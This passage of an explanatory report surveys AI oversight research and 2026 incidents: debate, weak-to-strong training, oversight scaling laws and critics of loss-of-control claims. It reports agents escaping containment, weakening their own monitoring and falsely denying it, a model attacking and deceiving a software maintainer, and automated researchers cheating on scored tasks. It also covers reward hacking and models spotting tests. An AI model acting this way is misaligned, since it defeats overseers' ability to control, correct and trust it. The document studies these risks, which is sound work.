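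Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, which made the checkers harder to trust. Some people worried that an AI asked to prove a difficult theorem might exploit such a bug instead, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this unprompted. He and his colleagues needed a checker they could trust, so they wanted one that came with a proof of its own reliability.

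The result was con-leche, one of the checkers that approved the Riemann proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also found the Riemann proof, but the verification did not rely on con-leche alone. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and checkers that do not depend on con-leche also approved the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them.

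### When nobody can state the goal exactly

The kernel can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one, which is harder than it sounds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean code states that if *n* is at least 3, then *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>*. But *a*, *b* and *c* can be zero in Lean, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. The statement is therefore false, and nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

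In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. Some formal theorem statements are also becoming too long for people to check. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these, the definitions of the sporadic groups.

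Most goals outside mathematics are as inexact as "never harm people". Suppose a health ministry asks an AI whether to merge two hospitals. Doctors, patients and the treasury would disagree about what counts as success, the results would take years to appear, and by then it might be too late to reverse the decision. The ministry could check parts of the advice, such as whether the costs add up, but it would have to rely on its own judgment for the rest, and a persuasive AI can influence that judgment.

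### Options that people have no words for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options for which people have no adequate concepts. He cannot give a direct example, because any option he could describe would be one that people can think of. Instead, he imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs from those humans' point of view.

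In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms, release them beside the ant colonies and spear them. The anteaters eat some of the ants. The ants would have objected, but they could not have forbidden a farm because they have no concept of one. Nobody can explain it to them afterwards either.

In another memoir, humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus arrives, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they cannot develop an antifungal drug. Many colonies collapse. In a later memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood modern physics. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, though its members disagree.

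Human overseers would face the same choice. They could approve only what they understand and give up much of what a superintelligence could do for them, or they could let it act on ideas they do not understand and rely on its judgment about what they would want. Conitzer assumes that the system follows its instructions, so better methods of control would not remove this difficulty.

The analogy holds only if a superintelligence would exceed people by as much as people exceed ants. Unlike ants, people can learn from explanations and build tools such as Lean. Conitzer doubts that people could understand everything important, even given enough time and help. As evidence, he says that people have made little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But physicists can test quantum theory very precisely without that intuition, because the theory predicts numbers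 that they can compare with measurements. The Riemann hypothesis is similar in that a person wrote down the question in 1859, whereas Conitzer worries about questions that no person could write down.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Nobody can test oversight on a superintelligence, so researchers study smaller gaps in capability. They let a less capable model or a non-expert judge a stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers already know, so they can count how often the overseer is right.

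One of the main proposals is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each debater win, so the judge does not have to find them alone. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate produced more accurate judgments than a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But some of these gains came from debaters who could quote a text the judge was not allowed to see. When judges could see everything, debate helped less or not at all.

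In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

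In the five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked much less once there was a critic. Debate succeeded in one pairing even though the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5 percent. With so few pairings, the researchers regard their explanation as a hypothesis.

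People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

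Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. With a single adviser, their accuracy ended close to 50 percent. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting reached 65.3 percent. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but most of the others gained little and some got worse.

Judging a stronger model is harder when the judgments are also used to train it, because the model then learns to do whatever wins approval. Reward hacking is when a model earns a higher score without doing the task better. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell,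 because the model had learned to write convincing wrong solutions.

When the researchers added a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when they trained the model directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training on the correct answers, though this was only about two percentage points. In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers stopped this by setting limits of up to 150 words, which also exclude valid criticisms that take longer to explain.

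### Weak teachers and strong students

The judges in these experiments only had to assess answers, but in weak-to-strong training the weaker model teaches the stronger one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original 2023 result, in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a GPT-2-level model, which stood in for humanity. The student outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them.

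*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard design:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples, and the researchers train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

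They then calculate the share of the gap that the student has closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half of the gap. The student can do better than its teacher because it learned a great deal in its earlier training, and the labels serve mostly to identify the task. Random mistakes in the labels may also partly cancel out.

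Systematic mistakes are more of a problem. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simplified mathematical model that the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's bias. This matters for human teachers because they often make systematic mistakes, such as preferring answers that flatter them. Unfamiliar material causes trouble too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students learned to classify images corrupted in 19 ways and did worse than their teachers in 11 of those cases.

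Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports the most impressive figure. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student model on a weak teacher's labels. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the performance gap in seven days. After another five days, and at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97 percent.

The best method also worked on new material, recovering 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in programming. But another of the agents' methods made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model than the student in the experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in their technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. This limits what the 97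 percent result can prove, because nobody overseeing a superintelligence would have the correct answers.

The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the student predict whether pieces of code were correct, but it ran the code to find out instead. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. Anthropic warns that future automated research could become too strange for people to verify, and calls this possibility "alien science".

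### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had many language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the models' general ability on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. The table shows their estimates for an opponent rated 400 points above the overseer.

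| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from an imaginary company | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin succeeds half the time in debate, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks next to the others. All four estimates assume the most favourable chain of overseers, in which a trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every link has to hold, and if each had a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that the whole chain holds would drop below half after seven links.

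The researchers fitted lines to the results of simple games and told the opponents to be deceptive, so these percentages are not forecasts for real systems. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working flaw but no better at hiding it.

The downward trend is more credible than the exact numbers because it also appears in other work. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, although an extra round of debate made up for this. In general, oversight becomes less reliable as the capability gap between the system and its overseer grows, though better methods can recover some of the lost reliability.

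### What happened with real systems in 2026

Researchers in the experiments knew where to look for mistakes, but companies that run AI agents often do not. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

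Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News reported on two more recent cases, which the company described on 20 October. In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring of them. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

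In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so an overseer who had only interviewed it would have misjudged it. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

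The security company Gray Swan compared models from several developers in December, using a tracker that records how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9 percent and 62.8 percent.

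Anthropic and OpenAI also have stronger models that they have not released, and Axios reported on 24 November that many of their employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. The companies have had trouble controlling these models in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

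### Two readings of the record

A pessimist can argue from this record that failures are already outpacing oversight. Agents escaped from a containment environment and weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. OpenAI can publish only the cases that somebody noticed, and the public learned of them afterwards. Even the people who build the systems have doubts, and the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress in September. But Lean's kernel is far less capable than Claude and still held Claude to an exact standard, so Martin goes too far in saying that people lose the ability to impose their will on models more capable than themselves "by definition".

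An optimist can reply that people found these failures, investigated them and published what they learned, as engineers do after an air crash. The UK institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. Gray Swan's results suggest that developers have a lot of influence over cheating, because the highest cheating rate was almost eighty times the lowest. Among Google's models, the rate fell from 62.8 percent for one model to 8.0 percent for a newer one.

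The improvement is hard to interpret, however, because the newer Claude models also more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at recognising a test, or both. Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many tasks. At 0.8 percent, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's.

The optimist's comparison with air crashes also holds only if people survive the failures. After each incident of 2026, developers could investigate, retrain the model and try again. People might not get a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence, so a method that relies on correcting mistakes afterwards could fail in that case.

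Failures in present systems are stronger evidence about superintelligence than successes are. An agent that disables its own monitoring shows that current training can produce such behaviour, though not that every future training method will. A model that passes its tests is even weaker evidence about a much more capable successor, because the successor might behave well only while people can stop it.

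Conitzer suspects that the methods engineers can test today are the least likely to carry over to a true superintelligence. He does not think the problem is hopeless, because advanced systems that are not yet superhuman might help solve it, or people might avoid a race and take a long time to think. People would still have to check those systems' work, but the gap in capability would be much smaller.

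## Why do some researchers reject the claim that control will be lost?

Many researchers who know that oversight has an uneven record still do not expect people to lose control, or do not expect the loss to be fatal. Some think a system can be extremely intelligent without having power over anyone. Others expect designers to give such systems harmless aims, or aims so good that nobody would need to control them. Some critics, many of them outside computer science, regard the subject as a story that serves the AI industry.

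### Cleverness without power

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, because both took a long time to spread and institutions shaped their effects along the way. They view AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

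Narayanan and Kapoor complain that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have made it hard to reason clearly about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They split intelligence into capability, what a system can do, and power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Because people have always gained power by using tools, and can use AI too, Narayanan and Kapoor compare an AI system with people who have AI of their own. They see no useful sense in which the system is the more intelligent of the two.

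Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to gain influence slowly. After a laboratory invents a method, somebody has to turn it into a product, and organisations then have to adopt it, change how they work and satisfy regulators. They think this takes decades, during which people can apply ordinary safety engineering. For example, a company can give an AI agent access only to the files its task requires, and install a circuit breaker that cuts the agent off if it behaves oddly. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. But they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

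In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar point about politics. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, not a single AI to outthink the world.

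One reader replied that developers can run thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI, which could pursue the same goals together. The Trevithick example supports this reply, because if inventive people are weak alone and strong in large numbers, a large population of cooperating AI systems might be strong too. The fact that power depends on trust and authority is not very reassuring either, because people could give both to AI systems that run companies well.

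#### What they have said since the advances of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view but clarified its limits. In May 2026 they explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs, not to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders have benefited because they can use the same tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

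In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He said one could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He discussed the framework again in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

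Both qualifications matter for control. An AI agent acting against its developer's wishes is like an attacker in that it does not need anybody to adopt it first, as with the OpenAI agents that broke out of their environment in 2026. Yampolskiy's first premise is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which is the discontinuity that Narayanan excludes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control. The framework could be right about the next decade of office work but offer little guidance on recursive self-improvement.

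Critics also dispute the comparison with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. But slow change would not make AI normal, because a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike any earlier one. The essay also disputes their predictions that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are a good test of the claim that greater intelligence brings little extra power, because anyone who could forecast and persuade far better than everybody else would be very powerful.

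### Designers choose the goals

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have this drive, he argues, because they evolved as a social species in which status mattered. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone and have little drive to dominate others. Nobody has to build such a drive into a machine. LeCun wants systems that choose the actions that best meet an objective set by people, within guardrails the systems cannot remove.

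Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, argues against LeCun that a machine could resist being switched off even without a drive to dominate. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. More generally, money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any goal. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards.

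Others share LeCun's confidence that designers have the advantage. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter hold that an AI's growing intelligence is no threat as long as the AI strives only to help people achieve their goals. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, adds that developers can set an AI's internal structure and aims, which employers cannot do with employees. He also argues that only one of many approaches has to work and that nothing is actively trying to prevent a solution. Baumann put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90 percent, then lowered it to 80 percent after considering other thoughtful people's views.

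#### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. He thinks this may be workable because there are vast written and filmed records of human behaviour, and because companies have a commercial reason to get it right. He says that if one household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the whole industry would go out of business.

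Russell and three colleagues analysed a simple version, the off-switch game, in 2016. Suppose a robot is considering an action that would gain 10 points if its owner would welcome it and lose 10 points if not. The robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the owner would welcome it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or ask first and accept a veto. In the table, the owner is assumed to always judge correctly.

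| The robot's choice | Owner would welcome it (60%) | Owner would not (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Because the robot is uncertain, its owner's veto is valuable to it, and it does best to ask the owner. It therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone without being forced to.

The result changes if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner judges correctly only half the time, asking is worth 1 point on average, and the robot does better to act at once. Let *q* be the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good, and let *p* be the chance that the owner judges correctly. With equal gains and losses of 10 points, acting is worth 10(2*q* − 1) and asking is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1). When *q* is above one half, asking is better only if *p* is greater than *q*, so the robot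 defers as long as it expects the owner to be more reliable than its own best guess.

This is a problem for superintelligence because in many cases *q* rises as a machine learns more about people, which gives it less reason to defer. Russell could reply that people know some things about their own wishes that no machine can observe, and that a machine which had learned their preferences correctly would do little harm by acting on them. But a machine that had learned the wrong preferences and was confident in them would ignore the veto when people needed it.

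#### Training instead of specification

All these proposals face a more basic difficulty. Developers train today's leading systems instead of writing goals into them, and a trained system may not pursue the objective used to score it during training. When OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in 2026, nobody at the company had asked them to. The advantage that Everitt and Hutter describe, that people decide an AI's goals, is therefore much smaller in practice than in theory.

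LeCun would accept part of this. He has long argued that language models are hard to control because of how they work, and that researchers should replace them with a different kind of system. His reply therefore concerns machines he hopes somebody will build, and it offers little reassurance about the systems companies are scaling up now, unless those companies change their approach.

Even a designer who could choose a system's goals perfectly would choose them for only that system. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument, which its author presents as a theorem, that someone could remove the safety features from a provably safe AI and distribute copies that nobody can recall, or develop an equally capable system that never had such features. This is hardly a theorem, because it depends on whether anyone would do it and whether others could stop them. But LeCun and Russell's designs cannot solve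 this problem by themselves, because somebody would also have to control the builders.

### A superintelligence that nobody needs to control

If a superintelligence wanted what is good for people, losing control of it might not be a disaster. Hinton made a similar argument at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He thinks trying to dominate systems much cleverer than people is hopeless. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, which works because evolution gave mothers an instinct to care. He wants researchers to build a similar instinct into AI, though he admitted he did not know how.

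LeCun called this a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years, and suggested building submission to humans and empathy into AI systems as guardrails. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton's framing at the same conference. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves.

Hinton's example shows that a stronger mind can care for a weaker one, but a baby has very little control over its mother, so his proposal is for safety without control. A baby can get its mother to feed it at night, but it has no say in where they live, whether she has another child or what medicine it takes, and it can't replace her or correct her judgment. Its mother also expects it to grow up and make its own decisions, whereas people under a superintelligence might remain dependent forever.

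#### Who should be in charge?

Yampolskiy uses his example of the self-driving car to argue that safety and control conflict. If people are in charge, they may give harmful orders, and if the AI is in charge, people don't have control. He therefore considers the control problem unsolvable "in a desirable way".

The first half of the dilemma sets a very high standard for safety. If a machine is unsafe whenever someone could misuse it, then almost nothing has ever been safe, because people in charge of cars, kitchens and governments also endanger themselves and others. That conclusion doesn't depend on any feature of AI. A malicious order to a superintelligence could do far more damage than a malicious driver, but that is a reason to restrict who may give which orders, as armies do with nuclear weapons.

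The second half of the dilemma is true by definition. It becomes an argument about safety only if an AI in charge would harm people, and Yampolskiy concedes that it might not. The first half is therefore about danger, while the second is about lost authority. The dilemma proves that nobody can have complete authority over a system and also be completely protected from their own bad decisions.

Many arrangements lie in between. A system could follow all orders except a short list that its owners had ruled out in advance, and the owners could change the list only through a slow procedure that required several of them to agree. Constitutions restrain voters and governments in much the same way, and people do not usually conclude that citizens have lost control of a country because it has a constitution. Yampolskiy objects that every known target for alignment leads to some unsafe outcomes. He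 cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who compares systems aligned with people's instructions, their intentions, their observed or informed preferences, or their well-being. The objection may well be right, but it does not show that every target leads to disaster.

The dilemma leaves open how people would know that an AI is aligned. Gordon Worley's definition, which Yampolskiy quotes, says that an aligned AI must learn people's values and that people must know enough about it to believe it shares them. Alignment therefore does not remove the need for oversight. People might be able to stop supervising a trustworthy superintelligence, but they would first have to establish that it was trustworthy, and if they were wrong, they might be unable to take back the control they had given it.

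The behaviour of present AI systems is some evidence against the claim, though researchers disagree about its weight. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a November 2026 disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about how future AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them. They disagreed partly about whether it matters that today's AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". It probably matters somewhat, because a kind system shows that training can produce kind behaviour, which some early writers doubted. But today's systems depend on people who can retrain or delete them, so their behaviour cannot show how they would act without that dependence.

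### Is the fear of losing control a form of hype?

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), thinks the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. He was responding to the alarm after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, a figure Hinton called "not unreasonable" on British television. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from. He says the real counterargument is about the framing, not the probabilities. In his view, the industry cultivates a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and warning that those inventions could kill everyone adds to the myth.

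James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more political case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn of catastrophe while building the systems they warn about, which lets them present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to warehouse workers whose movements algorithms direct and to people in neighbourhoods targeted by automated weapons. He also argues that governments have followed the industry's priorities. Britain set up an AI taskforce focused on extreme risks, while laws protecting workers from algorithmic surveillance became increasingly inadequate.

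Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such a story could last. "Deep hype" promises, or threatens, a transformation of civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can check it now, so investors can keep paying for it, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. He argues that venture capitalists benefit because the story both attracts money and makes private companies look like the proper stewards of humanity's future.

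Much of this criticism concerns motives, which matter when the evidence is someone's word. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment that readers cannot check as they would a calculation, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains from it and why his job should make him an expert on extinction. But motives do not affect a proof about undecidable problems or a record of what an agent did to its monitoring software, which anyone with the training can check.

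The motives are also more mixed than the critics suggest. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon gave up his job, and Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies altogether, which is hard to explain as advertising. Ball replies that enthusiasts and pessimists within the industry differ less than they seem, since both assume that the machines will be immensely powerful. That is true, but the assumption they share could still be correct.

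Belsunces Gonçalves comes closer to criticising the argument itself, since a prediction that can never be proved wrong is of little use. But some recent predictions can be tested. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so people will know within about a year whether he was right. Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote that artificial general intelligence was not technically feasible, which looks much less convincing now that AI agents do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

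O'Sullivan's complaint about present harms could be correct even if a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Governments have limited time, and work on one danger leaves less for others. But the two concerns overlap more than they did when he wrote. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim suffers a present harm and the developer has lost control of the agent. A law that held developers responsible for such damage would address both concerns.

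### One attempt or many

LeCun expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, as engineers corrected one failure after another. Narayanan and Kapoor also see control as something institutions keep adjusting. Such control can be partial for a long time and still be good enough.

Yampolskiy agrees that developers may get several attempts at easier versions of the problem. But he thinks they get only one at the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that partial safety is no use there. His position therefore does not rest only on the claim that control is impossible, because if the first attempt has to succeed, a problem that takes five attempts to solve is almost as dangerous as an unsolvable one.

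Yampolskiy quotes Paul Christiano's argument against impossibility, which is that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so a few years of failure are weak evidence that alignment cannot work. Even if the clean version of the problem is impossible, Christiano adds, researchers may be left with a long list of relatively easy tasks that require a concerted effort. A proof of impossibility would also be useful, he argues, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to.

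All of this is a good reason to keep working on the problem, but a decade of work will help only if there is enough time to do it. Christiano also worries that there may not be. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (November 2026) that Christiano had gone on Patel's podcast to warn about how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, though they also might not. Erdil, the more cautious of Patel's two guests, put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

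Partial control is enough if people can see failures in time to respond and can recover from any single failure. Both conditions are easier to meet when capabilities grow in small steps. The first system that people could not switch off would then closely resemble the one before it, so much of what developers had learned from the earlier system would still apply. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, the gap between the two systems could be so large that most of those lessons would be useless.

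Increasing capability in small steps does not remove the danger completely, because a system that had only been pretending to behave well could stop pretending at any step. Developers who rely on correcting their mistakes therefore need to know before they run each new system that they can still shut it down, and tests on its weaker predecessor cannot fully establish that.

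## Is building superintelligence an experiment on human subjects?

Building superintelligence is not an experiment on human subjects in the legal sense, because the builders would not be collecting data about most of the people they put at risk. But developers who expect to make AI safe by correcting failures as they occur are exposing other people to risk while they learn, and the rules for research on people restrict that kind of learning. AI development lacks several protections that those rules require.

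### How the claim developed

Yampolskiy made an early version of the argument in *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (2013). He noted that the law bans or restricts some experiments because they could harm the test subjects, and that moratoriums cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because those could devastate humanity. He classed research on artificial general intelligence with the dangerous technologies. He also thought a general AI might be conscious, so experiments on it could make it suffer. His argument did not mention consent, and the only experimental subject he identified in AI research was the machine.

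Ten years later, he described people as the subjects of the experiment. "They're running an experiment on 8 billion people," he said of the spread of chatbots in *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, a magazine article from April 2023, adding that he didn't think any of them had consented. In April 2026 he made the same complaint about superintelligence on the podcast Triggernometry (2026). People "cannot consent because they don't know what's going to happen", he said, since they might end up as the machine's happy pets or its abused ones. Earlier in the interview he had asked whether eight billion people agreed to an experiment that would automate their jobs. He also said that people who use chatbots as therapists are running an experiment on themselves.

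Yampolskiy uses "experiment" for releasing a chatbot, automating work and creating a superintelligence. Whether each is an experiment on human subjects needs a separate answer, because a company that releases a chatbot may study its users, whereas a superintelligence could harm people its makers know nothing about.

### What the rules for research require

American judges wrote *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Under the code, the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Subjects must be legally able to consent, free from force and deceit, and well enough informed to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". They may also leave the experiment, and the scientist in charge must stop it if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill them.

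Another article of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments when there is reason to believe they will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when the experimenting physicians are also subjects. AI developers could point out that a superintelligence would endanger them too. Sharing the risk might show that they are sincere, but the code still requires everyone else's consent.

The Belmont Report of 1979 followed the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It also distinguishes research, which tests a hypothesis to produce general knowledge, from practice, which aims only to help a particular patient. The report does not count a treatment as research merely because it is new, but it says radically new procedures should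 undergo formal research at an early stage.

The Common Rule turns these principles into US regulations. *45 CFR 46.102 Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual with whom an investigator intervenes or interacts to obtain data about them, or about whom the investigator obtains identifiable private information. A study has minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it may cause is neither more likely nor more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.

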